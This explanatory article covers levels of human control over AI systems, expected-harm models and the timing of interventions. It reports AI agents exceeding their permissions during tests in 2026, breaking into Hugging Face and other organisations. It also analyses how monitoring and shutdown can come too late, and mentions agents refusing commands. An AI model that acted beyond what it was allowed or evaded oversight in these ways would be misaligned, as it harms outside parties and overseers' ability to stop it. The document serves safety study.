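# Levels of human control over AI systems, from immediate intervention to no meaningful control

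## What a level of human control describes

A level of human control describes what people can still do about an AI system while it is doing something consequential. At the top of the scale, someone can stop the system before it does damage, and at the bottom, nobody can affect the outcome, not even the people officially in charge. Engineers and researchers have published several scales of roughly this kind for cars, weapons and software, but none has become the standard for AI systems in general.

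A company's accounts department could use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own with the help of other software, in two ways. In the first, the agent drafts payments and an accountant approves each one before any money moves. If the agent copies a wrong account number from a forged invoice, the accountant can take as long as she likes to catch the mistake before the company loses any money. In the second, the agent releases the payments itself and they settle within minutes. The accountant doesn't see the wrong number until she reads a report at five o'clock. By then the money is in the fraudster's account, and recovering it depends on the fraudster's bank and on how quickly the fraudster has emptied the account.

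The agent makes the same errors equally often in both arrangements, and only the accountant's power to do something about them differs. A level therefore applies to an operation, not to a product. Only consequential operations need a grade, meaning stretches of a system's activity that can have serious or hard-to-reverse effects. Releasing the money needs a grade, while reading invoices hardly does, even though the agent may spend most of its day on it.

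### The four levels

Level 1, immediate control, means that a person entitled to do so can stop or change the action before it does serious harm, with time to spare. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a driver whose car is parking itself. She sees a group of preschool children approaching and halts the manoeuvre until they have passed. The accountant who approves drafts also has immediate control, provided she has time to read them.

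Under delayed control (Level 2), intervention reliably limits harm but comes too late to prevent all of it. Bank fraud is a familiar example. As Manheim and Homewood note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), banks catch some fraudulent transactions in real time and discover others later, but still early enough to reverse them. When the fraud is discovered later, the customer is without the money for a while. A bank that recovers the money only by luck does not have Level 2 control.

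At Level 3, constrained control, people can still intervene, but the intervention is only partial, depends on someone else's consent, or does serious harm itself. For example, if an e-mail assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong address, its user can ask the recipient to delete it, but the recipient can refuse. Intervention can do serious harm when people rely on the system they would have to switch off, as when a hospital can halt a faulty ordering system only by halting its supply of medicines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

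At Level 4 (no meaningful control), nobody can change the outcome while the consequences are becoming final, whatever their formal authority. For example, a car's airbag inflates before the driver can react, so the driver learns of a mistaken firing only afterward. People still accept airbags because engineers set and tested the triggering conditions beforehand. Level 4 describes only whether people can intervene, so it doesn't settle whether a system is safe. That also depends on severity, which is how bad the credible worst outcome would be, regardless of its likelihood.

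This ladder condenses published scales into a working tool and has no official standing. Similar scales measure related but different things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of lost control (Deviation, Bounded and Strict), after a review found no settled definition of the term. Herrmann's ladder of interventions has six steps, which differ in how much mental effort they demand of the user, not in whether they come in time. The older numbered scales for cars and weapons mostly describe how work is divided between person and machine.

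Levels 2 and 3 also describe two separate limits on control. Delay concerns when an intervention takes effect, while constraint concerns how much it can change, whose permission it needs and what losses it causes. Researchers tend to distinguish the two. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, set out six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed, with the time a person has to decide and the ability to change the system's behaviour as separate dimensions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish too little "reaction time" from too little "reach" as ways of losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard-analysis method from systems engineering to AI, lists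 a human controller who never takes a faulty agent out of operation separately from one who does so too late.

A single scale has to combine how soon an intervention takes effect with how much it can reach. By convention, it ranks constrained control below delayed control, which can put cases in the wrong order. If a chemical plant leaks, a valve that immediately stops nine tenths of the leak gives its operators constrained control, while a complete shutdown that takes effect an hour later gives them delayed control. Most of the neighbours would prefer the valve, even though the scale ranks it lower. Because a bare "3" or "2" omits these details, assessors should also note how late the intervention comes and what it cannot reach.

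A stated level of control should also name who holds it. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative to the holder, so in the same situation some people may be in control and others may have lost it. For example, a bank's fraud desk may have delayed control over a transfer, while the company that lost the money has only constrained control because it can only ask the bank to act.

### Autonomy, oversight and control

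Autonomy, automation and control are often confused. Autonomy is what a system does unasked. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, applies "autonomous" to systems that perform tasks independently, with limited or no human assistance. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reserve the word for AI-driven systems and use "automation" for machines that perform predefined tasks by fixed rules. Under either usage, a system's degree of autonomy does not determine whether a person can intervene. A self-parking car does all the steering, but the driver can still stop it. A script that deletes old customer records every night has almost no autonomy, but if the company keeps no backup, nobody can recover records deleted by mistake.

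Oversight means watching and reviewing a system, while control means being able to change what happens. Manheim and Homewood found that regulators and scholars use the two terms interchangeably, and they propose separating them by when they happen and where in the organisation. They define control as operational: people or engineers exercise it before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives to do better next time. In their example of anomaly detection, software that alerts a person to something unusual provides oversight, and the person exercises control by intervening. Because an alert can't prevent harm unless someone can act on it, they conclude that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs some control behind it. Herrmann treats review and intervention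 as inseparable, since nobody can react to a failure without seeing it.

The ladder defines control slightly differently from Manheim and Homewood. They count limits that engineers build in beforehand as control, such as those on fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for a human to supervise. A grade on the ladder covers only what a person can do once the operation is under way, so it leaves out built-in limits, although they still count towards the operation's safety. Manheim and Homewood treat the reversal of a fraudulent payment as a form of oversight, a repair after the event, but on the ladder it is delayed control because it changes how much harm the customer ends up with.

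What a level describes depends partly on where one chooses to set the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can treat the inspector as a separate overseer of the line or as a working part of a larger system that includes a human control. Both descriptions are legitimate, and Manheim and Homewood ask only that whoever documents the system state plainly which method of supervision it uses and how that method achieves its purpose. The practical test for assigning a level is whether the inspector sees the product before it can hurt anyone and can hold it back.

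### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on the subject classifies human control by the person's position relative to a decision loop. A person *in the loop* takes part in the system's decisions as they happen, but authors disagree about how much this involves. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) requires constant and uninterrupted physical control. Herrmann describes the ability to intervene in every decision cycle. Manheim and Homewood observe that the term sometimes covers a person who only approves what the computer has already worked out. The term can therefore apply both to a pilot flying a helicopter by hand and to a clerk who clicks "approve".

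A person *on the loop* monitors and can override a system that runs by itself. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody approves or supervises the system's individual actions. Autonomous weapons are the standard example. A human activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks a target without further approval, and the operator may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

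None of these positions indicates whether a person can act in time. If the clerk has to approve 400 payments an hour, she has nine seconds for each, which is enough to click but not to check an invoice, so she will stop almost nothing even though she is in the loop. A warehouse manager who monitors an AI system as it reorders stock for next week is on the loop, supposedly a weaker position, but has several days to cancel. Whether either of them can prevent harm depends on how soon it would occur and how long they need to understand and react.

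Boardman and McNeish give several reasons why a person on the loop may be unable to intervene. An enemy or bad weather can cut communications. A point-defence system, which protects a ship or base against incoming fire, may have to respond too quickly for a person to step in. There may be more machines than one person can supervise, or more information than anyone can take in. A person can also lose control while their position in the system stays the same. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety arrangements assume a passenger can take the wheel in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. If someone then uses the car to transport only children, nobody on board can drive, even though the software is the same and there is still a person in the car.

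Manheim and Homewood trace part of the problem to the picture's origin in the "OODA loop" of the American strategist John Boyd, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. Scales built on the loop focus on who decides and who acts. But in Boyd's original work, nearly all the complexity is in orienting, or making sense of the situation, which is also where human supervisors mostly fail. An "approve" button lets the clerk decide and act, but it doesn't help her understand what she is approving.

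### Meaningful and nominal human control

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to name what the clerk lacks. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, according to Liu and Xu, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In Calvert's account, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said in 2016 that it requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the system's workings and the context; timely human action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to human reasons and intentions. *Tracing* requires that at least one human can control the system and bears moral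 responsibility for what it does.

The philosophers' version of meaningful human control does not require anyone to be operating the system when it acts. A weapon that officers have tightly confined in advance might satisfy it and still be at Level 4 on the ladder, because no one can stop the attack once it has begun. The level name "no meaningful control" therefore has a narrower meaning than saying that a system lacks meaningful human control in the full sense, and anyone who uses both vocabularies should say which one applies.

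Diplomats have not settled much the same question. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The UN's group of governmental experts preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, that wording prompted the group's chair to ask whether people may exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects a target, and what should determine its amount and timing. Turkey answered, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control should not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In November 2026 the states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, as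 Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so an agreed meaning is some way off.

The opposite condition, nominal control, is easier to recognise. A person is formally in charge but lacks the time, the information or the means to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish describe humans whom organisations include mainly to satisfy a policy requirement, or as a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The clerk with nine seconds per payment lacks time. In Liu and Xu's example, a doctor lacks the means. The doctor disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion and enters a correction, but the algorithm overrules it, however well the doctor understands the case and however much time they have.

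## Why late or limited control can dominate the risk

Risk assessors usually combine the consequence of an event with its likelihood, which is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of risk used in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022). This measure leaves out the chance that nobody corrects a mistake in time, so by this measure the company's two ways of using its payments agent are equally risky.

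### Three factors in expected harm

A fuller estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = failure rate × severity × chance that intervention fails

The failure rate is how often the system goes wrong in a given period. Severity is how much harm a failure does if nobody stops it. Using the credible worst outcome for severity gives a cautious upper estimate, while using the average loss gives an average one. The chance that intervention fails is the chance that, after a failure, people act too late or their action doesn't work.

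Suppose the agent misdirects 20 payments a year, each of $5,000. If the accountant approves drafts and misses one bad payment in 20, the company loses $5,000 a year. If the agent releases payments itself and the bank recovers only one in five, the company loses 16 payments, or $80,000 a year. To reduce that loss to $5,000 through accuracy alone, the agent's developer would have to cut its errors sixteenfold, to 1.25 a year.

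These quantities multiply, so halving any one of them halves the result, and none is inherently more important. The chance that intervention fails matters more than the failure rate when it differs more between the options being compared. An agent that fails one-tenth as often as its rival, but whose failures are twenty times as likely to escape intervention, does twice as much harm. Such a combination is easy to create, because a manager can switch off the approval step in an afternoon, while cutting errors tenfold may take years of engineering.

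In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) say that whether people intervene in time depends on the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how visible the system's state is, how often and how closely operators watch it, and whether they can correct a problem once they have found it. They consider automated stock trading especially hazardous because it can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before anyone realises something is wrong.

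A stop button does not guarantee that anyone will press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked button beside them, although anyone may press it. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

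The failure rate and the chance of failed intervention can also affect each other. Williams and Yampolskiy note that as a system becomes more automated, its operators pay less attention and understand it less well. Something similar could happen as a system becomes more reliable, since a supervisor who hasn't seen an error for months may check less carefully. If the agent makes half as many errors but the accountant misses one in ten instead of one in twenty, as many errors go uncaught as before.

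The formula suits one operation and one kind of failure at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki object to any universal rule that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because it hides differences in how harm occurs. The payments agent might mistype an account number or pay a forged invoice. The accountant may easily spot a mistyped number but rarely catch a good forgery, so the assessor should estimate the harm from each kind of failure separately and add the results.

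### When harm grows until someone stops it

Many failures keep doing damage until someone intervenes, so delay increases the harm each one does. The size of the increase depends on whether the harm accumulates steadily, accelerates or happens all at once.

Suppose a faulty e-mail assistant sends a malicious link to a colleague's assistant, which opens it and passes it on, and the number of newly infected accounts doubles every ten minutes. If one account is infected in the first ten minutes, two in the next ten, and so on, 63 are infected within an hour. If administrators cut off the assistants after half an hour, only seven are infected. In general, when the amount of new harm doubles every *d* minutes, the total harm after *T* minutes is proportional to 2^(T/d) − 1.

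Stopping the outbreak in half the time therefore cuts the harm from 63 accounts to seven, a ninefold reduction. Halving the number of outbreaks would only halve the expected harm, so the developer would have to make outbreaks nine times rarer to get the same reduction through prevention alone.

The advantage of a faster response depends on how many doublings fit into the delay. If people now intervene after *n* doublings, intervening in half the time divides the harm by 2^(n/2) + 1. This divisor is 9 for six doublings and 1,025 for twenty. If people already intervene well within the first doubling, it is close to 2, so halving the response time gains little more than halving the failure rate.

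Harm can also accumulate at a constant rate, as when a billing agent overcharges the same number of customers every hour. Halving the time to intervention then has exactly the same effect as halving the failure rate, and the company should choose whichever costs less. The two patterns start out almost alike and then separate quickly:

| Periods before intervention | Total harm if it doubles each period | Total harm if it stays constant |
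|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 |
| 6 | 63 | 6 |

The damage stops growing once there is nothing left to damage. If the company has only 63 accounts, all of them are infected after an hour, and an administrator who cuts her response time from three hours to two saves none of them. She has to respond in less than an hour to save any.

Other failures do all their harm at a single moment. If an agent will wipe a disk that has no backup four minutes after a fault begins, an administrator can save all the data by responding before then, but none of it afterwards. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, similarly argues that even a successful cancellation restores nothing once the action has become irreversible. The average response time is a poor guide in such cases, because an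 administrator who averages three minutes but sometimes takes five will sometimes lose the data.

### A formal model of automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, develop the three-factor argument mathematically. They write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here *F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *S* is the size of the loss and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation, or equivalently the chance that intervention fails. The equation's two main assumptions are that harm occurs only when a failure reaches execution and that the level of automation doesn't change how often the system fails.

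Srivastava and Sah show that if harm always follows once a faulty output takes effect, the probability of harm after a failure equals the probability that the faulty output takes effect. An organisation can measure the second probability more directly, by recording how often reviewers catch bad outputs and how quickly a kill switch works. But the assumption rules out much of what delayed control is meant to do, such as letting a bank reverse a fraudulent payment the next morning.

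Srivastava and Sah score automation on three dimensions and take the highest score as the overall level, so low scores on two dimensions cannot offset a high score on the third. Decision authority scores 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. The other two scores run from 0 to 1, one rising as people become less able to override the system and the other as they take longer to detect its failures. If a human approves each action (0.5) and can easily override the system (0.1), but nobody detects failures for days (0.9), the overall level is 0.9, whereas the average would be 0.5.

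The weakest-link rule works less well for decision authority, which mostly measures autonomy. Any system that decides for itself scores 1 on decision authority and therefore 1 overall, however easily people can stop it. A self-parking car would get this worst possible score even with an attentive driver's foot over the brake. An assessor who wants to measure the level of control should use the model's weakest-link rule but leave out the decision-authority score.

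Srivastava and Sah illustrate the equation with an invented lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The model fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures get through and the lender expects to lose $1,275,000 a month. With human review of approvals above $10,000, only 15% get through and the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender still saves $950,000. Without reviewers, the lender would have to cut the failure rate from 3% to about 0.5% to reduce losses by the same amount. The example shows how much can depend on oversight, but Srivastava and Sah assumed that reviewers would catch 85% of failures, so it is not evidence that real reviewers do.

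They also derive a rule for dividing a safety budget between preventing failures and stopping them from causing harm. In simplified form, the next dollar should go wherever it buys the larger percentage cut. They conclude that highly automated systems should shift spending towards oversight, but this doesn't follow from the rule alone, because preventing a failure is also worth more when most failures cause harm. Oversight deserves the money if an organisation has neglected it so badly that the first dollars buy a large improvement, which is plausible but has to be shown case by case.

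### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router was conventional automated software, not a modern AI system, but its failure is unusually well documented. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

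In late July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its order router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a defective function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders set off the old function, which kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled each order. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost more than $460 million.

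Knight had a chance to fix the fault before it lost any money. At about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending staff automated e-mails that named the router and the obsolete function. It sent 97 of them. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, and the monitoring tool lagged when volumes were high. Technology staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused new orders to set off the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded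 that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight's staff could disconnect the router, and eventually did. Most of the delay came from missing the warnings and then trying to understand the router's fault before disconnecting it. Disconnecting first and investigating afterwards would have limited the loss. At the average rate of about $10 million a minute, stopping after five minutes would have left a loss of roughly $50 million, though the actual figure would have depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions.

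But the SEC also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. A second technician would have cost very little, so Knight doesn't show that control mattered more than prevention.

Srivastava and Sah's own figures for Knight slightly favour prevention. They put the loss at $440 million, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and set the chance of failed intervention at 0.9. They then work backwards from the loss to a failure probability of 0.98 for each software installation, which they call the dominant risk factor. This calculation treats a single actual loss as if it were the average over many installations, so the 0.98 is not a measurement.

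Srivastava and Sah also estimate what two improvements would have achieved. Better oversight, including a kill switch with a five-minute trigger, cuts the chance of failed intervention to 0.15 and the expected loss to $74 million, a reduction of 83%. Better testing cuts the failure probability to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million, a reduction of 90%. Testing reduces the expected loss more because they assume that it cuts failures nearly tenfold, while oversight cuts the chance of harm only sixfold. With both improvements, the same arithmetic gives an expected loss of $7.5 million. The estimate for oversight may understate its benefit, since it holds the size of each loss fixed, although an early halt would have made the loss smaller.

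Srivastava and Sah leave testing their model to future work. They haven't established how steeply harm rises with automation, or whether automation and failure rates are independent. They suspect the two were linked at Knight, where heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing. They estimate that a proper study would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. It would also need records of failures that people caught in time, because incident databases mostly collect conspicuous cases. Until someone assembles such data, the equation is a sound way to organise an estimate but does not supply the numbers.

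### Where the time went in three incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside parties during tests. All three had people who could stop a test, and the incidents differ mainly in how long it took someone to realise they needed to stop it.

OpenAI had the earliest documented warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents going online without permission. About a month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Twelve days later, on 9 July, the agents began to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

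Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July. It had lasted four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had detected the intruder largely with its own AI. It did not yet know whose agents had carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what followed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Another monitoring alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents might be responsible. OpenAI blocked the evaluation that day, 23 days after its staff had decided to let the evaluation run and a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. OpenAI reported that the models involved were shut down by 23 July.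 It stopped training the main one on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Most of OpenAI's delay came in June, when people with the authority and the means to stop the evaluation judged that they didn't need to. After OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face hack, it blocked the evaluation within a day. Hugging Face responded faster but could only shut the agents out of its own systems. Only OpenAI could stop them at the source, and on 19 July they were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's network. Most of these response times come from OpenAI's own account. The outside researchers it invited examined only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

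Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. Axios reports that Anthropic, like Meta, said after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, and they dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months passed between the earliest incident and the disclosure. A company can notice and stop an incident long before disclosing it, so nobody can tell how much of the delay was a failure of control without knowing when someone noticed and stopped each incident.

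The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded much faster once it noticed a problem. Its agents acted against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. AISI reports that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within roughly an hour. By then, the agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

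AISI took about three days to notice the incident and one hour to act. Halving the hour would have shortened the incident by less than 1%, while noticing a day earlier would have shortened it by about a third. During that time, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected it, Scientific American reports. AISI knows of no real-world harm, partly because someone outside the institute happened to be careful.

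The cases suggest that organisations should work on noticing failures and deciding how to respond before they try to make the stop itself faster. The cases can't show how common late control is, because incidents stopped in the first minute rarely become news, so public accounts overrepresent the ones that ran for days.

### Where the argument fails

A delay in intervening matters much less when people can undo the harm. If an agent files a thousand documents in the wrong folders and the company has a backup, an administrator can restore them almost as well on Friday as on Monday. Srivastava and Sah expect automation to raise losses less in content recommendation, where people can correct errors afterwards, than in robotic surgery.

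Reversibility should be judged separately for each harm, though. Hugging Face could replace the credentials that the agents had taken, which made the stolen ones useless. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios, and replacing credentials doesn't retrieve those copies.

Weak control can also be acceptable when failures are very rare, as with airbags. Suppose one system fails once in a million hours and nobody can intervene, while another fails once in a thousand hours and its operators prevent harm 99 times out of 100. If their failures are equally severe, the system without human control does a tenth as much harm.

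It is hard to verify that failures are so rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, an engineer would need about three million hours of operation without a failure. A thousand hours without a failure only rule out rates above roughly one in 330 hours. Makers of mechanical parts can accumulate such records because the parts stay the same, but a developer who replaces the model inside an agent every few months can't assume that the old record still applies.

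Intervention can also do more harm than good. Knight's attempted repair did, and Perez points out that stopping an escalator without good reason can injure the people riding it. He also describes a much larger case, in which the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. Anthropic argued that nobody had shown any harm from the models. If it was right, the order deprived customers of the models for almost three weeks without preventing any harm.

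An assessor can include the cost of stopping in the expected harm. If one alarm in fifty signals a real failure and each stop costs $10,000, operators who stop at every alarm spend an average of $500,000 for each real failure they catch. This is worthwhile only if catching the failure prevents more than $500,000 of harm. Otherwise, operators do better to check each alarm before stopping.

How long operators can reasonably spend checking an alarm depends on how fast the harm is growing. In the e-mail outbreak, administrators who wait another ten minutes for confirmation lose eight more accounts if they are half an hour in and 64 more if they are an hour in. If the company has many thousands of accounts, an alarm too doubtful to act on at the start can therefore justify a shutdown later, even though the evidence is no stronger.

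## Comparing the time available with the time a human needs

An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect soon enough, so assessors have to compare two periods. The time available runs from the first fault to the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent serious harm. The time needed runs from the same fault until someone's intervention takes effect, including any time before anyone notices that something is wrong.

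Suppose an accounts department's AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account, and the payment settles ten minutes later. If the accountant takes four minutes to notice, one to decide how to respond and two to reach the bank, and the bank takes one minute to hold the money, she stops the payment with two minutes to spare. On a busier day she might need fifteen minutes and fail. Assessors therefore need to know how often people will be too late, as well as whether they would be in time on an ordinary day.

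### Finding the point of no return

The first step is to list the system's consequential operations. For each one, assessors ask what could go wrong and when a stop would no longer prevent serious harm. The payments agent might have three such operations:

| Operation | Fault | Point of no return | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | The agent enters the wrong account | The payment settles | 10 minutes |
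| Changing a supplier's stored bank details | The agent accepts a forged request | The next weekly payment run settles | A few minutes to 7 days |
| Deleting old invoices | The agent deletes current ones too | The nightly backup overwrites the last good copy | Up to 24 hours |

The time available for the second operation depends on when the fault occurs. If the agent changes the bank details on Monday and the payment run is on Friday, the accountant has four days to find out, but she has only minutes if the agent changes them just before the run. Cautious assessors use the shortest interval that could credibly occur.

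The last chance to prevent harm often comes before any damage is visible. A car travelling at 44 miles an hour covers about 20 metres a second and needs roughly 28 metres to stop under hard braking. It will therefore hit an obstacle unless the brakes are on at least about 1.4 seconds before it would reach it.

One fault can also have several points of no return. Hugging Face could still invalidate the stolen credentials after it was too late to recover the copied code. Assessors should therefore record a separate time for each serious harm.

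### Asking which interventions could come too late

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, offers a systematic way to find these points. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and how each controller learns what is happening. For every control action in the diagram, such as shutting down an agent, they ask whether harm could follow if:

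- nobody takes the action;
- someone takes it in the wrong circumstances;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it ends too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe action.

The answers about lateness help identify the points of no return. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI and describes each unsafe action in five parts: who acts, what they do, what is wrong with it, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. One of its cases is software that predicts sepsis in premature babies, so that clinicians can test before they would otherwise suspect an infection. An unsafe action here might be a clinician ordering tests too late, after the infection has spread. To describe the circumstances, the analyst has to work out what "too late" means, and can then set a deadline for ordering the tests.

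In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable models, which they reconstructed from public documents. The company's software engineers use an AI coding agent, and both the engineers and a safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent. In their analysis, a shutdown comes too late if an engineer waits until the agent has refused several commands, or if the safety team acts only after the agent has produced dangerous output. Restricting the agent's permissions comes too late if the agent has already finished its task.

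These descriptions still need times. Harmful code may do no damage until someone runs it, so the point of no return could come hours after the agent writes it, or seconds after if the agent can run commands itself.

The developers' documents put human review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both say this monitoring happens after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after an engineer has accepted the code. Some sessions last a whole day. If an agent goes wrong one hour into an eight-hour session and no automated filter blocks it, a human reviewer may not see the case for another seven and a half hours.

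Carlucci and colleagues also list reasons why a shutdown might come late. The safety team may recognise the problem but have to wait for internal approval. A warning may get stuck in a queue or lost among routine alerts. Staff who have seen many harmless warnings may no longer take them seriously. By the time the shutdown comes, other software may already have picked up the harmful output.

Their safety rules have three stages. People must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action fast enough. If they fall behind, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent and audit everything it did in the meantime. As written, the first rule requires the delay in oversight to be "shorter" than the agent's speed, which compares a time with a rate. It makes sense if it means people must be able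 to intervene before a harmful action takes effect.

The analysis shows where to look for delays, but not how long they are at any real company. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and they deliberately didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity.

### Measuring the time needed

A human needs time to notice the fault, decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect. These four stages correspond roughly to the sensor, the controller, the actuator and the process under control, which are the parts of a control loop that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* examines for failures. Timing the stages separately helps because delays in them have different remedies.

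| Part | Ends when | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person realises that something is wrong | Incident logs and planted errors |
| Deciding | Someone entitled to intervene chooses to do so | Unannounced drills |
| Acting | That person has given the command | Unannounced drills |
| Taking effect | The system stops causing harm | System logs from the drills |

To measure how long people take to notice a fault, the log has to record when the fault began and when a person understood the warning. The time the software sent the warning isn't enough, because warnings can go unread, as 97 e-mails did at Knight Capital. Logs also leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet, so an average based on them makes people look faster than they are.

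Drills should be unannounced, sometimes at awkward hours, and involve whoever is on duty. They often reveal that people are unsure who may give the order. Carlucci and colleagues found that the companies' public documents describe a power to pause or restrict a model without specifying who holds it, although the companies may have settled this internally. The same documents do identify someone who can authorise a model's temporary use before a full audit.

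The last part ends when the harm stops, which may be after the screen shows that the agent has stopped. The agent may have started other programs that keep running, or it may hold a login that still works after someone has withdrawn its permissions. After each drill, a technician should search the logs for the last thing the agent or its programs did.

Assessors should also time complete drills from beginning to end. Adding up the typical times for the four steps misses unusually slow responses. Using the slowest time for each step usually overestimates the total, because the slowest times rarely occur together.

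### Testing people with planted errors

An organisation can measure how often people notice faults by planting errors in their normal work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener responds. The accounts department could add forged invoices to the agent's drafts, provided it blocks payment of any that the accountant approves.

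Suppose she catches 45 out of 50 errors. Her measured catch rate is 90%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 99%, she would have to catch about 300 in a row. The company should also record how long each catch took, because an error she finds after the payment would have settled counts as late.

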